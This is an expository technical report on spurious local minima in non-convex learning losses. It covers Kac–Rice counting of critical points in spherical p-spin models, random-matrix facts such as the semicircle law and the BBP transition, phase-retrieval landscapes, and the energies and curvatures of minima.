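# Spurious local minima in non-convex learning losses: their number, their energies and when they trap gradient descent

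## Spurious minima, signals and random losses

A loss function assigns a number to every setting of a model's parameters, and the number is small when the model fits its data well. Training means searching for parameters with a small loss. The standard method, gradient descent, starts at some point and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction in which the loss falls fastest. On a convex loss, which is shaped like a single bowl, these steps lead to the bottom from any start. The losses of interest in machine learning are mostly not convex. They can have many separate valleys, sometimes exponentially many in the number of parameters, and gradient descent may stop at the bottom of one where the parameters are of no use. Such a point is called a spurious local minimum. Researchers study how many of these minima a loss has, how low the loss is at each, and which ones gradient descent reaches.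 Much of the answer comes from physicists, who worked out how to count the minima of random energy functions in order to understand glass.

### Critical points

Let L(x) be the loss at a point x with N coordinates. A critical point is a point where the gradient, the list of the N first derivatives, is zero. The Hessian, the symmetric N × N matrix of second derivatives, distinguishes the kinds of critical point. Each of its eigenvalues is the curvature of the loss along one of N perpendicular directions. At a critical point, the loss rises on both sides along a direction with a positive eigenvalue and falls on both sides along one with a negative eigenvalue. The index of a critical point is its number of negative eigenvalues. A local minimum has index 0, and a critical point with eigenvalues of both signs is a saddle. For example, the loss x₁² − x₂² has a single critical point, at the origin,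 where the Hessian has eigenvalues 2 and −2. This saddle has index 1, and the loss decreases away from it along the x₂ axis.

Most of the exact results concern losses on a sphere, where the coordinates satisfy x₁² + … + x_N² = N. Only movement along the sphere counts, so the gradient excludes the outward component and the Hessian has N − 1 eigenvalues. Because the sphere is curved, the slope of the loss in the outward direction shifts all of these eigenvalues by the same amount.

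### Two meanings of "spurious"

In the optimisation literature, a local minimum is spurious if its loss is higher than the global minimum. The function x⁴ − 2x² + 0.4x has one minimum near x = −1.05, where its value is about −1.41, and another near x = 0.95, where its value is about −0.61, so the second is spurious. A loss without spurious minima has a "benign landscape", a term that *Phase retrieval via overparametrized nonconvex optimization* (McRae, 2025) uses to mean that every local optimum is global, or at least a good estimate in the statistical sense.

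The other meaning needs a signal, a hidden vector v that generated the data and that learning should recover. If x and v both lie on the sphere of radius √N, their overlap is m = x·v/N, which equals 1 when x = v and 0 when the two are perpendicular. A minimum is spurious in this sense if its overlap with the signal is zero or vanishes as N grows, so finding it reveals nothing about v. *Who is Afraid of Big Bad Minima?* (Sarao Mannelli, Biroli and colleagues, 2019) uses the word this way, as does the rest of this report.

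The two meanings often apply to the same points, but not always. A minimum slightly above the lowest loss may be close to v, which makes it spurious to an optimiser but good enough for a statistician. Conversely, a good fit is not evidence of overlap. Phase retrieval means reconstructing a vector from the magnitudes of its projections on known directions, without their signs or phases. It arises in imaging, where a detector records a wave's strength but not its phase. Maillard, Bonnaire and Biroli (2026), in *Topological Exploration of High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Landscapes*, examined minima of a phase-retrieval loss that had zero overlap with the true vector. In both their calculation and their simulations, the projections of these minima matched the measured magnitudes closely, and far better than those of a random vector would.

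### Where a random start lands

With no information about v, the best we can do is start gradient descent at a random point on the sphere. Ros (2025), in *High-dimensional random landscapes*, gives a short argument for the size of the overlap m between this point and v. If we rotate the axes so that v points along the first one, then m = x₁/√N. The coordinates of a random point are all equivalent, so their squares have the same average. The N squares sum to N, so that average is 1. The average of m² is therefore 1/N, and a typical overlap has size about 1/√N.

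On an ordinary globe, with N = 3, this is 0.58, so a random point usually has a substantial overlap with the north pole. With N = 10,000 it is 0.01, an angle of about 89.4 degrees from the signal. The share of the sphere at overlap m shrinks like (1 − m²) to the power N/2, so at N = 10,000 an overlap of 0.1 is about 10²² times less likely than an overlap near zero. In high dimension, nearly the whole sphere lies close to the equator, the set of points with m = 0. Descent from a random start begins there, and the spurious minima are there too, so it risks meeting them first.

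### The pure p-spin loss

The loss of a real neural network is a sum over training data passed through non-linear functions, and the non-linearity makes its minima hard to count. Pacco (2025), in the thesis *Exploring high-dimensional random landscapes*, knew of no count of the minima for a fully connected two-layer network, even with Gaussian data.

Random polynomials are much easier to analyze. If the coefficients are Gaussian, then the loss, its gradient and its Hessian at any point are jointly Gaussian, so a few averages and covariances describe them completely. On a sphere without a signal, all points are statistically alike, so a calculation at one point holds for all of them. In high dimension, the Hessian is a large random matrix whose eigenvalue distribution is almost predictable. These properties make it possible to calculate the average number of critical points with the Kac–Rice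 formula. In 1943 Marc Kac used this approach to find the average number of real roots of a random polynomial in one variable. For degree 100, the formula that Pacco quotes gives about 3.6.

The standard specimen is the pure p-spin loss. Its name comes from magnetism, where each coordinate stands for a "spin" and each term couples p of them. Draw an independent standard Gaussian number J for every choice of p indices, and set

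H(x) = N^(−(p−1)/2) · Σ J(i₁,…,i_p) · x(i₁) ⋯ x(i_p),

where the sum runs over all choices of the p indices and x lies on the sphere of radius √N. For p = 3 this is a random cubic polynomial in N variables. At every point its average over the random J is zero. For two points x and y with overlap q = x·y/N,

average of H(x)H(y) = N q^p,

because only products of a coefficient with itself survive the averaging, and they add up to N^(1−p) (x·y)^p.

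This covariance determines all the statistical properties of the loss. Setting q = 1 gives a variance of N at each point, so the energy, which is the loss divided by N, has size about 1/√N at a random point. A random start therefore has energy close to zero, as well as overlap close to zero. The exponent p sets how rugged the surface is. The losses at two points with overlap 0.5 have correlation 0.125 if p = 3 and about 0.001 if p = 10, so for large p, a moderate move across the sphere leads to a nearly unrelated loss.

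Auffinger, Ben Arous and Černý (2010) used this scaling in *Random Matrices and complexity of Spin Glasses*. They derived formulas, valid at every finite N, for the average number of critical points of any given index in any range of the loss. *Geometry of spherical spin glasses* (2026) covers the extension to mixed models, which add up random polynomials of several degrees. Other works scale the loss differently. For example, Pacco's covariance is half as large, which divides every energy by √2 but doesn't change the total number of critical points.

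Subtracting r N m^p from H(x) hides a signal in the loss. The signal is a chosen vector v on the sphere, m is the overlap of x with v, and r sets the signal-to-noise ratio. The subtracted term is zero on the equator and largest at v. Ros explains that minimising the resulting loss amounts to maximum-likelihood recovery of v from a noisy tensor, an array of numbers with p indices.

### Two facts about random matrices

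Let W be a symmetric N × N matrix with independent Gaussian entries of mean zero, with variance 1/N off the diagonal and 2/N on it. When N is large, the histogram of its eigenvalues hardly varies from one draw to the next. As N grows, the histogram approaches the semicircle law, which has density √(4 − λ²)/(2π) for λ between −2 and 2 and zero elsewhere, so about a fifth of the eigenvalues exceed 1. The edges depend on the variance of the entries, and multiplying every entry by σ moves them to −2σ and 2σ.

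The law is also very rigid. Bonnaire, Ghio and colleagues (2023), in *High-Dimensional Non-Convex Landscapes and Gradient Descent Dynamics*, describe the eigenvalues as particles that repel one another inside a bowl. The probability of pulling one eigenvalue out past the edge of the spectrum is exponentially small in N. The probability of rearranging a finite fraction of them is exponentially small in N², so in practice this never happens.

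At a critical point of given energy, the Hessian of the p-spin loss is, up to a constant factor, a matrix of this type plus a multiple of the identity. Adding a multiple of the identity shifts the whole semicircle along the axis. If its left edge ends up above zero, the critical point is a minimum. If zero falls inside the semicircle, a finite fraction of all directions lead downhill.

The second fact concerns a weak but organised disturbance. Add to W the rank-one matrix θuuᵀ, where u is a unit vector and θ > 0 is the strength of the term. The semicircle itself does not move. What happens to the largest eigenvalue depends on θ:

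- If θ is at most 1, the largest eigenvalue stays at the edge, 2, and its eigenvector has vanishing overlap with u.
- If θ exceeds 1, one eigenvalue leaves the bulk and settles at θ + 1/θ. The squared overlap of its eigenvector with u is 1 − 1/θ².

At θ = 0.9, then, the largest eigenvalue does not reveal the extra term. At θ = 1.5 there is an isolated eigenvalue at 2.17, and its eigenvector has overlap 0.75 with u. This change is called the BBP transition, after Baik, Ben Arous and Péché.

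Bonnaire and colleagues derive the rule by adding the noise gradually. The matrix is θuuᵀ at time t = 0, with one eigenvalue at θ and the others at zero, and becomes W + θuuᵀ at t = 1. At time t, the upper edge of the bulk is at 2√t, and repulsion from the bulk has pushed the isolated eigenvalue up to θ + t/θ. The distance between them is (θ − √t)²/θ, which reaches zero at t = θ². The isolated eigenvalue therefore joins the bulk before t = 1 if θ is below 1 and is still separate at t = 1 if θ is above 1. In a matrix of finite size N, the change is gradual, over a range of θ of width about N^(−1/3), or 0.05 for N = 10,000.

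Subtracting the rank-one term instead of adding it gives an eigenvalue at −(θ + 1/θ). In a Hessian, this eigenvalue may correspond to a downhill direction, so the rule can help predict when a minimum stops trapping gradient descent.

For p = 2, the loss is −½ xᵀ(W + θuuᵀ)x on the sphere, with the signal along u. Its critical points are the eigenvectors of W + θuuᵀ, each with either sign, so there are only 2N of them. The only minima are the two that belong to the largest eigenvalue, and they have the same loss, so neither is spurious. For θ below 1, however, these global minima have no overlap with the signal. For θ above 1 they do overlap with it, and gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, reaches them from a random start in a time that grows only like log N. For p ≥ 3, the number of critical points is exponential in N, and no argument this simple is available.

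### Where the proofs stop

Proving that a non-convex loss has no spurious minima is one way to explain why gradient descent works on it. Such proofs exist, mostly for the optimiser's sense of "spurious", but they require strong conditions. For phase retrieval with the usual quartic loss, which compares squared magnitudes, McRae reports a guarantee of no spurious minima once the number n of Gaussian measurements is of order N log N. Numerical evidence suggests that a fixed multiple of N is enough, but the standard proof methods fail below order N log N.

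One way round this is to replace the unknown vector with a matrix of several columns, which gives descent more directions in which to escape. For a loss that compares the magnitudes themselves, McRae's result needs only a constant number of columns. For coded diffraction patterns, a measurement scheme modelled on physical imaging, *Stable Recovery and Benign Overparameterized Landscapes for Phase Retrieval* (2026) proves a benign landscape with a number of columns of order log⁵(2N). At N = 10,000, log⁵(2N) is about 95,000, so the matrix would have more columns than there are unknowns unless the constant in front is small.

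Gradient descent can succeed even when these conditions don't hold. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues observed that it finds good minima "very far from the regime under mathematical control", and they analysed a model in which that distance can be measured. The model's loss combines a quadratic and a cubic random polynomial that hide the same signal. With the noise in the cubic part fixed at one particular level, gradient flow from a random start begins to recover the signal when the signal-to-noise ratio of the quadratic part passes 2.0. Exponentially many spurious minima still exist at a ratio of 2.3, but they are gone at 2.7. The threshold of 2.0 comes from a physicist's derivation that has not been rigorously proved, though it agrees with numerical solutions of the equations that govern the flow.

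A loss built from data behaves similarly. For their version of phase retrieval, Maillard and colleagues calculate that the average number of spurious minima falls to zero only at about 7.5 samples per parameter. But from about 4.4 samples per parameter, every point still counted as a minimum has a downhill direction that the count leaves out, so the 7.5 figure overstates the difficulty. Simulated gradient descent with N = 512 starts to succeed at an even lower ratio, where the lowest spurious minima are still stable according to the calculation. The calculation gives average counts, and a positive average does not establish that a typical loss has any spurious minima.

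The absence of spurious minima is therefore sufficient for success but not necessary. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues suggest that the surviving minima may attract such a small part of the sphere that a random start almost never leads to them. Testing this idea requires knowing how many minima there are at each level of the loss.

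## How the minima of a random loss are counted

When the number of minima of a random loss grows exponentially with N, nobody can list them one by one. But the Kac–Rice formula gives their average number over many draws of the loss as an integral over the points of the sphere.

### Zeros of a derivative

Let f be a smooth random function of one variable. Its critical points are the zeros of f′. To count them, choose a small ε and consider the set of x where |f′(x)| is at most ε. This set consists of one short interval around each critical point. Near a critical point c, f′(x) is approximately f″(c)(x − c), so the interval has length 2ε/|f″(c)|. It is wide where the function is nearly flat and narrow where the function curves sharply. If we integrated the constant 1/(2ε) over the set, flat critical points would count for more than sharp ones. Multiplying the integrand by |f″(x)| removes this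 bias, and each critical point then contributes exactly 1 as ε goes to zero. Averaging over the random draws of f gives

average number of critical points = ∫ φ_x(0) · ⟨ |f″(x)| given f′(x) = 0 ⟩ dx,

where φ_x(0) is the probability density of f′(x) at the value zero and the angle brackets denote an average over draws.

The pure p-spin loss with N = 2 makes a good test, because its sphere is a circle and a single angle θ describes each point. If we rescale the loss to variance 1 and call it f(θ), the covariance between its values at two angles is the p-th power of the cosine of their difference. Differentiating this covariance shows that f′ has variance p, f″ has variance 3p² − 2p, and the two are independent at any one point. The integrand is then √(3p − 2)/π everywhere, and integrating over the circle gives an average of 2√(3p − 2) critical points. For p = 2 this is 4, which matches the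 2N eigenvector solutions of the quadratic loss. For p = 3 it is about 5.29. A random cubic on a circle has either two or six critical points, so this average implies that about 82% of draws have six.

### The formula in N dimensions

On the sphere in N dimensions the gradient has N − 1 components, and the absolute value of the determinant of the Hessian takes the place of |f″|. Near a critical point, the region where the gradient is shorter than ε is an ellipsoid. Its half-axes are ε divided by the absolute values of the Hessian's eigenvalues, so its volume is that of a ball of radius ε divided by |det Hess|. Weighting by the determinant again makes every critical point count once:

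average number with energy in B = ∫ φ_x(0) · ⟨ |det Hess(x)| · 1[energy at x lies in B] given grad(x) = 0 ⟩ dx.

The factor 1[…] equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Montanari and Sen (2022), in *A Friendly Tutorial on Mean-Field Spin Glass Techniques for Non-Physicists*, sketch a proof along these lines. The proof requires that no critical point has a Hessian eigenvalue of zero, which holds with probability one for the p-spin loss.

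According to Ros, the earliest calculations for spin glasses left out the absolute value around the determinant. Without it, each critical point counts as +1 or −1, depending on whether its index is even or odd. On a circle, where minima and maxima alternate, this signed count is always zero. On a sphere of any dimension it is 0 or 2, however many critical points the loss has. The omission has little effect at energies where almost all critical points are minima, but it makes the total count badly wrong. Fyodorov, in *Counting Stationary Points of Random Landscapes as a Random Matrix Problem*, stresses that the absolute value is essential for energy functions with many extrema.

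### The Hessian of the p-spin loss

For the p-spin loss most of the formula simplifies. Since all points of the sphere are statistically alike, the integral is the area of the sphere times the integrand at one point. A convenient choice is x = (√N, 0, …, 0). Nearly all terms of the polynomial vanish there, and the remaining ones involve different coefficients J:

- The energy is J(1,…,1)/√N, which uses one coefficient.
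- The gradient in direction i, for i from 2 to N, is the sum of the p coefficients with one index equal to i and all others equal to 1.
- The second derivative in directions i and j uses only coefficients with i and j in two places and 1 everywhere else, and its size is of order 1/√N.

No coefficient belongs to more than one of these groups, so the gradient at a point is independent of the energy and the second derivatives there, and the condition "given grad(x) = 0" can be dropped. The second derivatives form a symmetric Gaussian matrix with variance p(p − 1)/N off the diagonal and twice that on it. This matrix is √(p(p − 1)) W, where W is the random matrix with the semicircle law between −2 and 2, but with N − 1 rows instead of N.

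The curvature of the sphere adds its common shift, which depends on the outward slope of the loss. Because every term of the polynomial has degree p, the energy determines that slope, and the shift is −pE. The result is

Hessian at energy E = √(p(p − 1)) W − pE · I,

where I is the identity matrix. Auffinger and colleagues prove this as a statement about the Hessian at any point with a given value of the loss. Because the gradient is independent of the Hessian, the critical points at that energy follow the same law.

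So the energy alone fixes where the semicircle sits. For p = 3, half of all directions lead downhill at energy 0, where a random start lies. At energy −1 the share is about 14%. The whole semicircle lies above zero once E is below the threshold energy

E_th = −2√((p − 1)/p),

which is about −1.63 for p = 3.

### From a determinant to a complexity

The remaining factor is the average of |det(√(p(p − 1)) W − pE · I)|. The logarithm of this determinant is the sum of the logarithms of the absolute eigenvalues, so it is of order N and depends on the eigenvalues only through their histogram. Because the semicircle is rigid, a histogram that differs from it has probability of order exp(−cN²), while the determinant gains a factor of order only exp(c′N). Rare matrices with unusual histograms therefore contribute negligibly to the average, and the semicircle can replace the histogram. Let Ω(t) be the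 average of log|λ − t| for λ distributed according to the semicircle law. For t between −2 and 2, Ω(t) = t²/4 − 1/2.

Each factor in the Kac–Rice formula now grows or shrinks exponentially in N, at these rates:

| Factor | Rate per dimension |
|---|---|
| Area of the sphere of radius √N | ½ log(2πe) |
| Density of the gradient at zero | −½ log(2πp) |
| Density of the energy at E | −½ E² |
| Average absolute determinant | ½ log(p(p − 1)) + Ω(E√(p/(p − 1))) |

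Adding the rates gives the annealed complexity of all critical points at energy E, the growth rate of their average number:

S(E) = ½ log(p − 1) − (p − 2)E²/(4(p − 1)) − K(E).

The last term K(E) is zero for energies between E_th and −E_th. For E below E_th it equals

K(E) = (2/E_th²) ∫ √(z² − E_th²) dz, with z running from E to E_th.

S(E) is largest at E = 0, where it equals ½ log(p − 1). For p = 3 and N = 100, this rate alone gives 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, critical points. Auffinger and colleagues calculated the factor in front of the exponential, which grows like √N and raises the count to about 4 × 10¹⁶.

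Substituting the semicircle is not quite a proof, because the logarithm is unbounded near zero and a few eigenvalues very close to t could matter. Montanari and Sen note that the argument yields only an upper bound. *Complexity of Random Energy Landscapes* (Fyodorov, 2004) gives an exact method. The joint density of a Gaussian matrix's eigenvalues contains the product of all differences |λ_i − λ_j|, and the absolute determinant is the product of all |λ_i − t|. Multiplying the two gives, up to a simple Gaussian factor, the joint density of the eigenvalues of a matrix that is one row and one column larger, with t as the extra eigenvalue. Up to that factor, the average absolute determinant is therefore proportional to the larger matrix's density of eigenvalues at t, for which random matrix theory has a closed formula at every N.

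Fyodorov applied this to a random Gaussian function inside a quadratic bowl of curvature μ. If J is the strength of the random part's curvature, the complexity of his model is ½(μ²/J² − 1) − log(μ/J) for μ < J. At μ = J/2 and N = 100, the average number of critical points is roughly 10¹⁴. The exponential growth ends at μ = J. A hidden signal can have a similar effect, as later sections discuss.

### Keeping only the minima

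Auffinger and colleagues applied the extra-eigenvalue trick to the sphere and kept track of the index. Let λ₀ ≤ λ₁ ≤ … be the eigenvalues of W, now with its full N rows. Then, exactly and for every N,

average number of index k with energy in B = 2√(2/p) (p − 1)^(N/2) · ⟨ exp(−N(p − 2)λ_k²/(4p)) · 1[λ_k lies in √(p/(p − 1)) B] ⟩.

For p = 2 and B the whole line, the right side is 2 for every k, which is correct because each eigenvector gives two critical points of the same index. For larger p, the energy of a critical point of index k behaves like the eigenvalue with k others below it, so a minimum corresponds to the smallest eigenvalue, λ₀.

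Under this correspondence, a minimum with energy above E_th would need λ₀ to lie well inside the semicircle, so a finite fraction of the eigenvalues would have to move. Auffinger and colleagues prove that the probability of finding even one minimum at a fixed distance above the threshold is at most of order exp(−cN²). Below the threshold the semicircle is already entirely positive, so requiring a positive Hessian does not change the count on the exponential scale. The complexity of minima is thus S(E) for E below E_th and minus infinity above it.

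The probability that one eigenvalue is pulled out of the semicircle decays exponentially with dimension, at rate K(E). Below the threshold, a critical point of index k needs k further eigenvalues outside, so the complexity of such points is S(E) − kK(E), and saddles of fixed index are exponentially rarer than minima. Summed over all energies, the minima have complexity ½ log(p − 1) − (p − 2)/p. For p = 3 this is only 0.013, against 0.347 for all critical points. At N = 1,000, this gives about half a million minima among some 10¹⁵⁰ critical points.

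The derivation relies on Gaussian coefficients and rotational symmetry, and recent work relaxes both assumptions. *Universality of Annealed Complexity in the Spherical Pure p-Spin Model* (2026) treats coefficients that combine a general random part with a Gaussian one, and applies the Kac–Rice formula only to the Gaussian part. *Landscape complexity beyond invariance and the elastic manifold* (2021) handles Gaussian Hessians that are very different from the matrix W. Losses built from data need a further extension to non-Gaussian Hessians.

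### Average and typical numbers

Gradient descent runs on one draw of the loss, and a typical draw can have far fewer minima than the average over all draws. Suppose N = 100 and one draw in 22,000 (a probability of exp(−0.1N)) has exp(0.3N), or about 10¹³, minima, while every other draw has exp(0.1N), or about 22,000. The average is then about 490 million, which is 22,000 times the number in a typical draw, and nearly all of it comes from the rare draws. A sample of a thousand draws would have a 4 or 5% chance of including one of them.

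The annealed complexity is the logarithm of the average count divided by N, which is 0.2 in this example. The quenched complexity averages the logarithm of the count and then divides by N, so the rare draws hardly affect it, and its value is 0.1. The annealed complexity is always at least as large as the quenched complexity because the logarithm is concave.

The average in this example would barely change even if the common draws had no minima at all. Subag (2015), in *The complexity of spherical p-spin models*, points to a class of mixed models that behave this way. Below certain energies, their average number of critical points is exponentially large, but the probability that even one exists goes to zero.

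By Markov's inequality, the probability that a loss has at least one minimum in some range is no larger than the average number of minima there. If the annealed complexity is negative, typical losses therefore have no minima in that range. Auffinger and colleagues used this to prove that the lowest energy of the p-spin loss cannot lie below the point where S(E) reaches zero. The average alone did not give them the matching upper bound, so they also used Talagrand's proof of the Parisi formula for the free energy. Their argument covers only even p.

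### Where the two agree

For the pure p-spin loss without a signal, rare draws do not dominate the average count. Subag proved this by computing the average of the squared count. For every p ≥ 3 and any level between the lowest energy and the threshold, the average of the squared count divided by the square of the average count tends to 1 as N grows. The number of critical points below that level, divided by its average, therefore converges to 1 in probability. Nearly all critical points in this range are minima, so the result also holds for minima.

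The squared count is the number of ordered pairs of critical points, and the Kac–Rice formula applies to pairs as well. The two Hessians in the formula are correlated, so the extra-eigenvalue identity no longer helps. Subag instead bounded their determinants using the rigidity of the semicircle. The growth rate of the number of pairs depends on the overlap q between the two points. If the rate is largest at q = 0, typical pairs are perpendicular and behave as if independent, and the rate is exactly twice that of the average count. The rate would be larger at some other q if a few rare draws with many critical points dominated the average. Subag showed that the maximum is at q = 0 for all energies that occur in the model, though one step of the argument relies on numerical evaluation of certain expressions by computer.

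Above the threshold, where saddles dominate, Subag's theorem shows only that the average square matches the squared average up to factors that grow more slowly than exponentially. That is still enough to stop exponentially rare draws from dominating the average. Subag and Zeitouni (2021), in *Concentration of the complexity of spherical pure p-spin models at arbitrary energies*, proved full convergence of the ratio at these energies for p ≥ 32, and the 2026 review *Geometry of spherical spin glasses* still reports the result with that condition. For saddles of a fixed index, *The number of saddles of the spherical p-spin model* (2020) establishes the match on the exponential scale. The review reports such a match for mixed models only when they are close to a pure one, and only near the extreme energies.

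### Counting in a typical draw

Once the loss contains a signal, annealed and quenched complexity can differ at nonzero overlap with it, and the typical count needs its own method. Ros, Ben Arous and colleagues (2018), in *Complex energy landscapes in spiked-tensor and simple glassy models*, combined the Kac–Rice formula with the replica trick, a device from the physics of disordered systems. Write C for the number of critical points at a given energy and overlap with the signal. The trick starts from the identity

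log C = limit of (Cⁿ − 1)/n as n → 0.

When n is a whole number, Cⁿ counts ordered groups of n critical points, called "replicas", and the Kac–Rice formula gives its average as an integral over n points on the sphere. The integrand depends only on the overlaps of these points with the signal and with one another. It is the product of the volume of configurations with those overlaps, the joint density of the n gradients and energies, and the average product of the n determinants. The n Hessians are correlated, but Ros and colleagues find that this does not affect the leading exponential order, so the last factor splits into n separate determinants like the one above. They then assume that all pairs of replicas have the same overlap, choose the overlap that dominates the integral, and continue the resulting expression from whole numbers n to the limit n → 0.

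Some of these steps are unproven. The equal-overlap assumption is a guess, which Ros and colleagues expect to be accurate because the model's lowest-energy states are arranged comparatively simply. The calculation also takes N to infinity before n goes to zero, the reverse of the order in the definition. Finally, a function's values at the positive integers do not determine its values near zero.

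The numerical example above shows how the continuation can fail. There, the average of Cⁿ is close to exp(0.1nN) + exp((0.3n − 0.1)N). When N is large, the second term dominates at every whole number n ≥ 1, so the whole-number moments grow at the rate 0.3n − 0.1. Continuing this rate to n = 0 and taking its slope there gives 0.3, the complexity of the rare draws. The correct answer is 0.1, which comes from the first term, but that term dominates only below n = 1/2. The error is detectable in this case because C⁰ is always 1, so the rate must be 0 at n = 0, whereas 0.3n − 0.1 equals −0.1 there. The rate that Ros and colleagues obtain does vanish at n = 0, and their method also gives the annealed result for the loss without a signal, in agreement with Subag's theorem. Both checks are encouraging, but neither rules out a change of the dominant term between n = 1 and n = 0.

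### Basins of attraction

Even an exact count of the typical number of minima gives each minimum the same weight. The determinant in the Kac–Rice formula cancels the size of the neighbourhood around each critical point, so a broad minimum and a narrow one both count once. The calculation does not include the basin of attraction, which is the set of starting points from which gradient flow ends at a given minimum. The basin depends on the shape of the loss along the whole path of descent, far beyond the region that the Hessian describes.

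A count therefore cannot test the suggestion of Sarao Mannelli and colleagues that a random start almost never leads to a spurious minimum. If each of half a million spurious minima had a basin of attraction covering a fraction 10⁻²⁰ of the sphere, a random start would lead to one of them with probability 5 × 10⁻¹⁵. A count also doesn't show which minima gradient descent is more likely to reach. In the pure p-spin loss, minima exist at energies from the threshold down to the lowest energy, but Ros reports that gradient flow from a random start, followed for any time that does not grow with N, only approaches the threshold energy from above and reaches none of the deeper minima.

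## The energies of minima in a loss made only of noise

In the pure p-spin loss, the energy of a critical point almost determines the curvature there. The eigenvalues of the Hessian at energy E follow a semicircle whose lower edge lies at p(E_th − E), where E_th = −2√((p − 1)/p) is the threshold energy. In high dimension, only critical points below this threshold can therefore be minima. For p = 3 the threshold is −1.633 and the lowest energy of the loss is −1.657, so in the limit of large N all the minima lie in a band narrower than 1.5% of the loss's depth.

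### Layers of saddles

Below the threshold, index-k critical points have complexity S(E) − kK(E), which reaches zero at an energy E_k that rises with k. Auffinger and colleagues proved that a typical loss has no critical points of index k or more below E_k.

For p = 3, this gives E₀ = −1.6570 and E₁ = −1.6529, and every critical point between these two energies is a minimum. Saddles with one downhill direction appear at −1.6529, those with two at −1.6503, those with ten at −1.6426 and those with a hundred at −1.6356. These energies converge to the threshold at −1.6330. Above it, the number of downhill directions at a critical point grows with N.

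The layers imply a minimum height for the barriers between minima. Any path from the lowest minimum to another must reach at least the height of the lowest saddle of index 1, so it climbs by at least (E₁ − E₀)N, or about 0.0041N for p = 3. Badiei Khuzani (2026) gives a constant of about 0.011 for p = 4 in *Spectral gap bounds for Langevin dynamics in mixed spherical spin glasses*, and points out that nobody has shown that the lowest path stays near this minimum height.

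The constant is small, but the barrier grows with N, while the differences in loss between the lowest minima do not. *Geometry of spherical spin glasses* reports that, for large N, the lowest critical values of the total loss are distributed like a Poisson process, in which points fall independently of one another. Their density increases exponentially with the loss, at a rate equal to the slope of the complexity at E₀. For p = 3 this rate is 0.625, so the second-lowest minimum lies on average 1/0.625 = 1.6 above the lowest, whatever the dimension. At N = 10,000 the barrier between them is at least 41. The deepest minima are also nearly perpendicular to one another, so their parameters are almost uncorrelated even when their losses are almost equal.

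### Why most minima are nearly flat

Most minima lie close to the threshold, because the number of critical points rises steeply with energy and the threshold is the highest energy at which they can still be minima. For p = 3, the complexity of minima is ½ log 2 − 1/3 = 0.0132 at the threshold and 0.0071 halfway down the band, and it falls to zero at the bottom. At N = 1,000, this gives about half a million minima near the threshold and 1,250 near the middle.

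Deeper minima are also more sharply curved. The smallest curvature at a minimum of energy E is p(E_th − E), which is zero at the threshold and, for p = 3, rises to 0.072 at the lowest energy. Even at the deepest minimum of a random cubic, the largest curvature is 9.87, about 137 times the smallest.

Minima at the threshold are marginal, meaning that the lower edge of their eigenvalue semicircle touches zero. The density of eigenvalues falls continuously to zero at that edge, which physicists call a pseudogap. For p = 3, about 0.18% of the directions have a curvature below 0.1, while the average curvature is 4.9. At N = 10,000 that is 17 or 18 nearly flat directions, along which a small disturbance meets very little resistance.

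### How large N must be

The complexity is a limit, and for p = 3 the limit is a poor guide in moderate dimension. The rate 0.0132 alone gives fewer than 4 minima at N = 100 and 3 × 10⁵⁷ at N = 10,000. The exact formulas of Auffinger and colleagues also contain factors that grow more slowly than exponentially. With these included, the average counts are approximately as follows:

| N | All critical points | Critical points below E_th | Minima at any energy | Average energy of the minima |
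|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 × 10¹⁶ | fewer than 1 | 200 | −1.51 |
| 1,000 | 3 × 10¹⁵² | tens of thousands | 4 × 10¹⁰ | −1.59 |
| 10,000 | 5 × 10¹⁵⁰⁷ | 10⁵⁶ | 10⁷² | −1.62 |

In all three dimensions, most of the minima lie above the threshold energy, because the edge of the semicircle is sharp only as N → ∞. For p = 3, the average number of minima is 1.63 · 2^(N/2) · ⟨exp(−Nλ₀²/12)⟩, where λ₀ is the smallest eigenvalue of the N × N matrix W and 0.816λ₀ corresponds to the energy. Setting λ₀ = −2 gives an exponential growth rate of 0.0132. In a finite matrix, however, λ₀ typically lies about 1.2N^(−2/3) inside the edge.

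Moving λ₀ inward by a small distance x multiplies the exponential by about exp(Nx/3), while the probability of such a matrix falls roughly like exp(−N²x³/24). The product is largest when x is about √(8/(3N)), which multiplies the average count by a factor that grows, to leading order, like exp(0.36√N). This factor does not change the complexity, because its logarithm divided by N tends to zero, but it exceeds exp(0.0132N) until N reaches about 750. The theorem that rules out minima at any fixed distance above the threshold still holds, since x shrinks as N grows.

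A random cubic in 100 dimensions thus has about 200 minima on average, few enough for a computer to search, and the layers are not visible. Exponential growth starts to matter at around N = 1,000, and the narrow energy band predicted for the large-N limit is still not resolved at N = 10,000. Both the number of minima and the relative width of the band grow quickly with the degree. For p = 10, the complexity at the threshold is 0.299, which gives about 10¹³ minima at N = 100 from the rate alone, and the band runs from −2.135 to −1.897, or 11% of the depth.

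Direct enumeration is possible only in much lower dimensions. Badiei Khuzani used Newton's method to find the critical points of random quartics (p = 4) at N = 8, 10 and 12, but treats the results as checks of shape and trend because these sizes are too small to reach the asymptotic regime.

### Mixed losses

The strict link between energy and curvature holds only for polynomials of a single degree. Consider a loss that adds a random cubic and a random quartic, each contributing half of the variance, and let E₃ and E₄ be their contributions to the energy at a point. The total energy is E₃ + E₄. The outward slope, which shifts the whole spectrum, is 3E₃ + 4E₄, because a term of degree p grows like the p-th power of the radius. Two critical points can therefore have the same energy but different curvatures. For example, a point with E₃ = −0.8 and E₄ = −0.9 and a point with these values exchanged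 both have energy −1.7, but the semicircle is centred at 6.0 for the first and 5.9 for the second. Its half-width in this loss is 6, so the first point is a marginal minimum and the second is a saddle with many downhill directions.

Auffinger and Ben Arous (2011), in *Complexity of random smooth functions on the high-dimensional sphere*, worked out the general case. Write the covariance of the loss at two points with overlap q as Nν(q), where ν is a polynomial with ν(1) = 1, and let ν′ and ν″ be its first two derivatives at q = 1. The Hessian at energy E is then distributed like

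√ν″ W + (τZ/√N − ν′E) I, with τ² = ν″ + ν′ − ν′²,

where Z is a standard Gaussian variable independent of W. For a single degree τ is zero, and the formula reduces to the one for the pure loss. For a mixture, the probability that the shift differs from −ν′E by a fixed amount s is about exp(−Ns²/(2τ²)). This is exponentially small in N, whereas moving a finite part of the semicircle has a probability exponentially small in N². Since the number of critical points is itself exponential in N, it can outweigh the smaller penalty, and minima exist above the threshold even in the limit.

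For the equal mixture of degrees 3 and 4, ν′ = 3.5, ν″ = 9 and τ² = 0.25. The formulas then give these energies:

| Energy | What happens there |
|---|---|
| −1.733 | Lowest energy of the loss |
| −1.716 | Marginal minima begin |
| −1.690 | Threshold: most critical points at this energy are marginal |
| −1.680 | Minima are most numerous |
| −1.644 | Minima end |
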